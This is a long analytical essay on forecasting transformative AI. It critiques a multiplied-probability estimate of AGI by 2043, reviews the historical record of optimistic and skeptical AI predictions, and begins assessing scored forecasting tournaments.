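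The products add up to 15.6%, which rounds to 16%. This total excludes combinations that come out at almost exactly $25 an hour, and including them would raise it to about a quarter. Excluding them makes sense because the $25 also has to cover training and, in many jobs, a robot. But the total is only a rough guide, because it changes so much depending on whether these borderline cases are included.

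The estimate of the brain's computation matters even more. Each tenfold reduction in the estimate adds ten percentage points to the result. With an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and everything else unchanged, the step has a probability of about 66%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered how many chips and how much power it would take to train AGI and run enough of it to do a tenth of the world's work. They gave equal weight to seven scales of need, from under 100,000 wafers (the silicon disks that manufacturers cut into chips) and one gigawatt to over a billion wafers and 10,000 gigawatts. They thought success was 98% likely at the two smallest scales and no more than 3% likely at the three largest. Their seven probabilities average 46%.

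### What the 0.4% refers to

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders regard expensive superhuman AGI as a much lower bar than transformative AGI, which has to be cheap and widely deployed. For example, they wouldn't count human-level AGIs that advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers as transformative if they needed outsized computing resources. They also wouldn't count robots that could do most human labor but cost more than low-wage workers.

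Three of the five technical factors come mainly from this definition. An AI could be superhuman even if it cost thousands of dollars an hour, had no robot body, and ran in only a few data centers. Without those three factors, the probability is the product of the two algorithm factors, 60% × 40% = 24%. Including the social factors would reduce this to about 9%.

The 24% only illustrates how much the definition matters, and the authors didn't offer it as a forecast of superhuman AI. It could be too high, because their algorithm factor covers systems that can learn what people can do, not systems that surpass the best experts. A superhuman system must also be affordable to run, even if the limit is far above $25 an hour. But the 24% could also be too low, because the 40% for fast learning covers jobs such as cooking, which superhuman AI as defined here wouldn't have to do.

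### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying is legitimate if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. For three events, the exact rule is

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

People often use the probability of *B* on its own instead, and the result is too low when the same causes make both events more likely. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

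Suppose a project has ten steps and each has a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6%. Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In an easy world each step succeeds 95% of the time, and in a hard world only 25%. Each step still has a 60% chance on its own, since that is the average of 95% and 25%. But the chance of completing all ten is

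½ × 0.95<sup>10</sup> + ½ × 0.25<sup>10</sup> ≈ 30%.

That is about 50 times the answer for independent steps. The difference arises because each success is evidence that the world is easy:

| Steps completed so far | Chance that the world is easy | Chance that the next step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 79% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 95% |

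A forecaster who multiplied the ten figures in the last column would get the correct 30%. But people find it hard to imagine that nine steps have succeeded and then judge the tenth on that assumption.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a well-known failure of this kind. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at a 2% chance of winning. But a candidate who has won five stages probably has better than even odds in the sixth, and Trump won the nomination.

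Some steps in their chain share at least one cause, the amount of computation AGI needs. If AGI needs little computation, it is cheap to run and takes fewer chips and power stations to deploy. They allowed for part of this connection by assuming cheap AGI when they estimated the need for chips. But they still gave three-sevenths of the weight to scenarios that need 100 million wafers or more. By their figures, running the AGI workforce would take at most about 30 million wafers, so those scenarios depend on extremely expensive training.

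A forecaster who thinks the computing requirement is small would raise both probabilities. The probability for running cost rises to 66% with the lower brain estimate, and the one for chips and power rises to 79% without the three largest scales. This one change of mind raises the total sevenfold, from 0.4% to 2.8%.

Dependence between the factors can raise the result by only a limited amount. For factors that always succeed or fail together, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise keeping the probability of the least likely one and setting the rest to 100%. Doing this for all five technical factors gives 16%, or about 6% with the social factors included. To get a higher figure, one would have to change the estimates or add routes that the chain leaves out.

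### The authors' defense and the critics' replies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and say that their figures are already conditional. In a world on the way to transformative AGI, they expect people to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today, so their figure for those is much higher than it would be without that condition. They also expect more regulation and higher risks of war and engineered pandemics, all of which lower the total. They offer the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method doesn't always give tiny numbers.

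They reply that their steps are general enough to cover most parallel routes. The only specific technology they assume is the silicon transistor. They put the chance that something better replaces it in time at about 0.3%, partly because major transistor improvements have typically taken 12 to 40 years to get from prototype to mass production.

Readers raised both points when the essay appeared, and Sanders answered many of them in the comments. One critic argued that the steps aren't separate hurdles, because progress in one area can compensate for a shortfall in another. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, more chips can make up for worse algorithms, and a very capable AI could do useful work with clumsy robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities exceeds its average by multiplying the chances that each quantity exceeds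 its own average. Each of those chances is 50%, so multiplying them gives 3%, but the sum exceeds its average half the time.

Sanders replied that the factors were conditional, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Multiplying conditional probabilities still gives the probability that every step succeeds, and the critic's point is that the outcome could happen even if some steps fail. The objection is most convincing for algorithms and computation, since more of one can clearly make up for less of the other. It is weaker for robots, because software can't do physical work without a body, and the definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work.

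Another critic noticed that five of the factors describe bad luck, such as a war that might delay AGI, and none describes good luck. The critic proposed three events that could speed up AGI: an international race, scientific breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each had a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI in time, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 3%. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't given such scenarios explicit probabilities and called it "very reasonable to do so."

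The 14% comes almost entirely from the three invented figures of 5%, so it isn't a good forecast either. The critic also raised the possible reply that if the obstacles are as serious as the essay suggests, most worlds that miss the 2043 deadline miss it by decades, so a lucky event would have to speed up progress enormously. Still, the calculation shows how fragile a very small probability is, because anyone who gives 0.4% is also assuming that all the unlisted routes to success add up to less than that.

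The same critic questioned whether the probabilities for the social factors were conditional on the earlier steps. The essay's estimate of the risk from war centers on Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips were made in 2023. But the earlier steps assume that the world has already expanded chip production enormously, probably in many countries, so losing Taiwan would matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might have relied too heavily on the chip industry as it was in 2023.

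Together, the replies show that the published figure is too low even on the authors' own premises, but not by how much. Even if the authors kept their general outlook, the total could plausibly be several percent, which would still make transformative AGI by 2043 unlikely.

### The factors in late 2026

None of the ten factors has been settled, because the deadline is 16 years away, but some of the assumptions behind them can already be checked.

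**Running cost.** The lowest requirement that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered was 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s or less, and they gave it a 10% probability. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second uses about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Even at their 2023 price for computation, it would cost about 50 cents an hour to run. Models of roughly this kind now prove difficult theorems and complete some paid freelance projects. They aren't AGI, and the abilities they lack may need more computation, but 10% now looks far too low for the bottom of the range.

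**Chips and power.** The essay estimated that in early 2023 NVIDIA was producing the equivalent of about a million A100s a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. An H100 is about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, so Broadcom was adding computing power at roughly 25 times NVIDIA's earlier rate. The essay allowed for training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. The highest estimate for any model so far is 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, for GPT-6 Astra, which is just below that range. If AGI needs a training run near the low end, chips and power are a modest obstacle, but no plausible expansion would supply the high end by 2043.

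Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based much of their doubt about algorithms on tasks that had resisted decades of work, mainly self-driving. In 2023 they wrote that Waymo had spent 14 years on the problem without reaching human-level performance. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's own analysis, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month California also barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation the essay warned about. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had written that commercial success this decade wouldn't surprise them, so Waymo's progress is a reason to raise their 60% estimate for algorithms somewhat, but it doesn't prove the estimate was wrong.

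The 40% for fast learning looks too low for work on computers. Developers already train models on thousands of practice environments at once, which is one of the three solutions the essay proposed, and they release better models every few months. The doubt remains for jobs that depend on physical practice or slow feedback from other people.

The robot factor is the hardest to judge. At 20,000 working hours per robot, the essay's scenario requires about 40 million new robots a year, far more than are currently produced.

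**Social factors.** No war, pandemic or depression has stopped the growth of chip supply since the essay appeared in mid-2023. If those risks are spread evenly over time, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding all three until 2043 from 60% to about 66%. Regulation and deliberate delay remain possible. Anthropic chose to postpone a training run by at least six weeks, but a pause that short hardly matters for a 2043 deadline.

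The most important thing to test is how the factors are linked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that early AI would speed up progress much. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped to design better computers, but growth did not suddenly take off in either case. They also argued that research is limited by what people will pay for, not by a shortage of brainpower. Sanders said the biggest disagreement with critics was probably over how fast AI improves itself.

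Davidson estimates that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. This is early evidence from one company, and software research is easier to speed up than building a chip factory. But if AI keeps speeding up work on algorithms, chip design and robots, success at one step will make success at the others more likely. The steps will then behave more like the easy and hard worlds than like ten separate coin flips.

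## How past predictions of fast progress and of hard limits turned out

Most of the ten probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied are personal judgments, and so are most other forecasts of superhuman AI. One way to assess such judgments is to check how earlier ones turned out. AI researchers began predicting human-level machines in the 1950s, critics soon replied that the field was close to its limits, and both groups were sometimes badly wrong.

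### The first forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known early forecast when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) and many other accounts date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to the original texts, found it in a 1960 essay. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 by the usual dating, and machines still can't do all human work.

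The rest of the essay is more cautious. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reads the essay mainly as an argument about how people and machines would divide the work. But Simon claimed that machines would be *able* to do all the work, and he was wrong. He had also predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline.

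Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The statistician I. J. Good made a series of forecasts. The later ones concerned an "ultraintelligent machine," which is a stricter standard than superhuman AI because such a machine would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever."

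| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | happened in 1997 |
| Good, 1959: a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | missed |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | missed, and still not true in 2026 |
| Good, 1962: machines start an explosion in science | 1978 | missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | missed |
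| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is substantially solved | about the 1990s | missed |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | missed |

Good's 1965 forecast implied only a probability above 50%, so a single miss doesn't show it was unreasonable. The series of forecasts as a whole looks worse, because the expected date kept getting later. Good was right about one technical point, though. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel," and today's AI chips perform thousands of operations at once.

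The most extreme forecast from the period may not be genuine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years." Minsky denied saying it, and Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald." The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still lists the quotation as Minsky's, but it is too doubtful to count in his forecasting record.

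Many of their colleagues were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. The other 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also careful. In 1961 he pointed out that a computer can imitate another machine only if someone can describe it exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. He suggested that tasks such as recognizing patterns might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single part has a simple job, which is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

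### Forecasts based on computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a more systematic method. He estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and then extended the trend in computer prices to see when machines would match it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates changed:

| When | Estimate for the brain, operations per second | When computers would match it |
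|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | in about 10 years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo program |
| Late 1970s | about the same | in about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| Mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1990s | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The first estimate was a good argument from limits. AI researchers of the time had computers that did about a million operations a second. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that was enough for human-level AI if someone had the right ideas, while Moravec thought such machines were a million times too slow. His colleagues found this "horribly pessimistic," but nobody has since produced human-level AI on anything like those machines.

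Moravec's hardware forecasts also did well. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. A $700 graphics card from 2020 performs about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, so the second prediction also came true early.

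The Virginia Tech machine matched Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody knew how to make it do what a brain does, and human-level AI did not follow. In 1998, Bostrom used a similar method to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. That forecast remains open until about 2033.

Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Dettmers disputed in 2015, also predicted how faster computers would change daily life. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting anything that had come true by 2011. Of the 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true," 46% were "false" or "weakly false," and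 the rest were undecided. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 predictions correct.

Armstrong and colleagues considered Kurzweil's 42% impressive for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. They had no baseline, such as the score of an ordinary engineer writing in 1999, so it is hard to say how impressive it was. Luu, who graded several famous futurists by a different method, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%. Kurzweil's longer-range predictions did much worse than his ten-year ones. When 34 volunteers judged 105 of his predictions for 2019, about half of their verdicts were "false" and a quarter were "true" or "weakly true."

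AI researchers have predicted some advances too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates researchers gave in surveys with what later happened. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it could not do so by then.

### The study of 95 forecasts

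Individual examples can mislead, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, usually the year the predictor gave or the middle of a range.

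Predicted dates were commonly 50 years apart, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI in that range, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and might be repeating old mistakes. They suggested that predictors may choose a date about 20 years away because it makes the work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them soon.

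They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority. As a result, Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

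Predictions differ considerably by the forecaster's field. The table combines Armstrong's new analysis with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which has 65 predictions after cleaning. "AGI researchers" are people who worked specifically on general AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
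| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

These groups are small, with only six futurists and six others since 2000. Still, the table suggests that people working on general AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists choose that work.

The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts found that survey respondents tend to give dates about a decade later than similar people do in public statements, as one would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

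The joke that AI is always 20 years away therefore makes the clustering sound like stronger evidence than it is. The collection has only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, so researchers weren't constantly promising AI during those years. Most of the predictions were made after 2000, and many of their deadlines are still ahead.

### Early arguments that AI had reached its limits

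The perceptron was an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that such networks can't do certain simple things. A standard example is a unit that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. The four possible inputs then require:

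- inputs 0 and 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0: *w*<sub>1</sub> > θ
- inputs 0 and 1: *w*<sub>2</sub> > θ
- inputs 1 and 1: *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ θ

The middle two conditions imply that *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, the sum is also greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, another whether both are, and a third can output 1 when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. They judged intuitively, without a proof, that extending their work to such networks would be "sterile." Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and research funding "soon dwindled to almost nothing," according to a standard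 textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The theorems are still true, but in the 1980s researchers popularized backpropagation, a method for training many layers, and nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 depend on it.

In his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the other main approach, which was to program intelligence as explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He argued that human thought depends on context, on tolerating ambiguity and on processes people aren't aware of, and that the rules captured none of these. He also described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty.

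Dreyfus's 1965 report offered no formal proof, but much of it was right. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak and was impressed when he read it. Armstrong and colleagues called its predictions "astoundingly prescient." They also noted that an outside observer in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the computer scientists over a philosopher with no experience in the field.

Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly toward building intelligent machines, and he recommended thinking about "non-digital automata" in the long run. According to Muehlhauser, Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when his argument applied only to digital computers programmed with symbolic rules. Later programs that learned from examples could translate text and handle ambiguous questions, and they ran on the same kind of digital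 hardware. Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess was outdated much sooner, in 1967, when he lost a game to an MIT program called Mac Hack.

Two official reviews had more effect on funding. In 1966 an American committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect." The government canceled its funding for translation research. The committee's modest claim held for decades, until programs trained on large collections of translated text became good enough for everyday use.

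In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government. He argued that the field had achieved far less than it promised, largely because of the "combinatorial explosion." A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35<sup>10</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, possible sequences of ten moves (five by each side). But a program doesn't have to examine them all. A method called alpha–beta pruning skips sequences that can't change the choice of move, and in the best case it leaves about 100 million.

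Lighthill inferred that only programs with detailed knowledge of a narrow field were likely to succeed. The British government ended AI support at all but two universities, then restored funding in the 1980s. Lighthill's prediction was mostly right for the first few decades. The commercial successes of the 1980s were narrow "expert systems," such as one that saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. General-purpose systems came much later, when programs acquired broad knowledge through training instead of relying on experts to write it down.

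### The predicted end of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and expected this to continue for at least ten years. He later revised the doubling time to two years. Even before 2000, people had predicted the end of the trend so often that engineers joked that the number of such predictions doubled every two years. Transistor density has risen a few hundredfold since 2000.

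Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 190 transistors per square millimeter. Apple's A14 phone chip of 2020 had about 134 million. That is a 700,000-fold increase in 49 years, or a doubling every two and a half years. People who expected the pace to slow were partly right, but growth continued throughout that half century despite predictions that it would stop.

Many of the warnings were about real obstacles, but forecasters mistook each obstacle to the current method for the end of the trend. In the 1980s, many engineers thought that printing circuits with light would fail for features much smaller than a micrometer. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths and better optics. Others doubted that anyone would pay for the factories, which now cost as much as $20 billion each, but growing sales have paid for them so far. The trend will end eventually, since a transistor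 needs at least a few atoms.

The limit on clock speed did take effect. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to *CV*<sup>2</sup>*f*, where *C* is capacitance, *V* is voltage and *f* is clock speed. For decades, when engineers shrank every dimension by a factor *k*, they could also divide the capacitance and voltage by *k* and multiply the speed by *k*, so each transistor used 1/*k*<sup>2</sup> as much power. Since *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many transistors fit in the same area, heat per square millimeter stayed the same.

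In the mid-2000s, leakage current stopped engineers from lowering the voltage much further. With *V* fixed, the same shrinking would multiply the heat per square millimeter by *k*<sup>2</sup>, or double it each time transistor density doubled. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and the best desktop processors today run at less than twice that speed.

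Computing kept improving after clock speeds stalled because designers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. Anyone who judged computing by clock speed would have wrongly concluded that progress was nearly over. NVIDIA's H100 runs at less than 2 gigahertz, about half the speed of that Pentium 4, but does tens of thousands of times as much arithmetic each second. Doing many operations at once doesn't help programs whose steps must run in order, but it suits neural networks well.

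### Limits that held

Some claims of impossibility have an excellent record. Inventors have tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, which would do work forever without fuel. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining such proposals in 1775, and nobody has ever built one. Armstrong and colleagues describe conservation of energy as a prediction about every perpetual motion machine that anyone will ever make.

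Physicists also say that nothing can carry matter or information faster than light. The energy of an object with mass *m* moving at speed *v* is

E = *mc*<sup>2</sup> / √(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>),

which grows without limit as *v* approaches the speed of light, *c*. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, has raised the energy of protons about 14-fold, from 450 to 6,500 billion electronvolts. This increased their speed by only about 650 meters a second, to 3 meters a second below the speed of light. In 2011 a team in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel slightly faster than light, but the cause was a badly connected cable.

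Both claims rule out a result no matter how someone tries to achieve it. A critic of perpetual motion doesn't have to study the wheels and magnets, because any machine that gives out more energy than it takes in violates conservation of energy. Both claims also rest on laws that experiments have tested under a very wide range of conditions. These laws rule out the result directly, so the argument doesn't need a further premise that could be wrong. The arguments of Dreyfus and Lighthill had none of these strengths. Minsky and Papert had a proof, but it covered only one class of networks.

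Even a permanent limit may do little to stop people from getting what they want. Perpetual motion machines are impossible, but a solar-powered watch can run for years without a new battery because it takes in energy from outside, and that is what many buyers would want a perpetual motion machine for.

### Why the predictions failed

The same few mistakes explain most of the failures on both sides.

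| Mistake | In predictions of limits | In predictions of fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong step from a theorem to the world | Readers of *Perceptrons* applied proofs about one layer to neural networks in general | Optimists knew that a computer can imitate any machine, but overlooked the need to describe the machine first |
| Treating one design as all designs | Dreyfus extended a criticism of symbolic programs to digital computers | Early researchers expected methods that worked on games and puzzles to work everywhere |
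| Ignoring software | Thompson and colleagues mostly held methods fixed in their 2020 cost projections | Moravec's hardware dates left open when anyone would find the right algorithms |
| Ignoring money | Dettmers's 2015 schedules left out the rise in spending on AI computing | Moravec's 1974 date depended on an Apollo-scale program that nobody funded |
| Vagueness | Dreyfus wrote that the boundary "may be near" | Simon wrote of "a visible future" |

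Critics who predicted limits often understood the methods of their time better than the enthusiasts did, and their specific predictions held up for years or decades. Their most damaging mistake was to generalize from one design to all designs and claim that no other method would work. The optimists more often underestimated what machine intelligence would require. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about three million times as fast as that computer.

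Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind," progress from steady work and money, from "insight," which needs a new idea. Moore's law and Moravec's hardware forecasts were about grind, and they did well. Predictions that depended on when someone would have an insight did badly, whether they expected it soon or never. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge found a computer-checked proof with Claude 14 years later.

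Vague predictions are harder to learn from. In the 1970s, McCarthy estimated that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the estimate was almost certain to be right. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much because the forecasts were often too imprecise to grade and seldom included probabilities.

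### Which predictions people remember

Lists of failed predictions give a distorted picture of how often each side is wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people whose forecasts had failed by August 2026, and all but one had expected progress too soon. The list is, by its own description, a sample, and it includes only dated claims whose deadlines have passed, leaving out forecasts that succeeded. It also can't include a claim that machines will *never* do something, even after a machine has done it, because such a claim has no deadline.

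Human-level AI has not arrived, so every forecast that it would arrive by a date now past was wrong, and everyone who said it wouldn't arrive by then was right. The same was true of forecasts of powered flight until 1903. This record is evidence that AI was harder than the optimists thought, but we can't use it to tell how accurate the doubters will be in the year human-level AI arrives.

Stories about foolish skeptics distort the record the other way. Armstrong and Sotala quote an unnamed Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. People repeat such remarks because they are funny, but few remember the engineers who correctly doubted in the 1950s that families would soon drive atomic cars.

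An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 experts each say that some technology won't work, and 900 of them are right. If people remember half of the wrong claims but only 1% of the right ones, they will remember 50 errors and 9 successes. They would conclude that skeptics are wrong about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

Recent success in AI may be having a similar effect. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews admits that he dismissed several people who staked their careers on AI and later became influential. He was right to reconsider, but journalists seldom write such essays about people who made equally bold bets on technologies that failed.

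The best protection against these distortions is a complete list of predictions written in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is skeptical of many claims about AI, published one on January 1, 2018. It covers self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He grades it himself every year (Brooks 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*). Self-grading has risks, as Kurzweil's scores show, but anyone else can check Brooks's results because the dates were fixed in advance.

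## How scored forecasts of AI have done since 2021

Brooks's scorecard covers one skeptic's predictions. Comparing skeptics with optimists requires many people to put probabilities on the same precise questions before anyone knows the answers. Several organizations have collected such forecasts in recent years, and enough deadlines have passed to grade many of them.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

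By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
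| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. One of their forecasts failed within a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, but GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, according to a leak.

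One explanation, from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, is that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He thought people who knew AI mainly from the news would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. Relying on this long record of failed optimism misled them this time.

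The experts' better scores are weaker evidence about leading AI researchers than they seem. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. The two groups also gave nearly the same forecasts for 2030 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so their views of where AI was heading didn't differ much.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

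Both groups also expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which improved their scores on AI but worsened them on climate technology, so the results don't support a general rule that technical optimists are right.

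Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result doesn't show how a trend line would have done on AI alone. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't clearly beat the trend line.

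### Experts on the LEAP panel

The same institute later started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members for new forecasts every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen more carefully for their knowledge of AI than those in the tournament. The report on LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers that 277 of them gave in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

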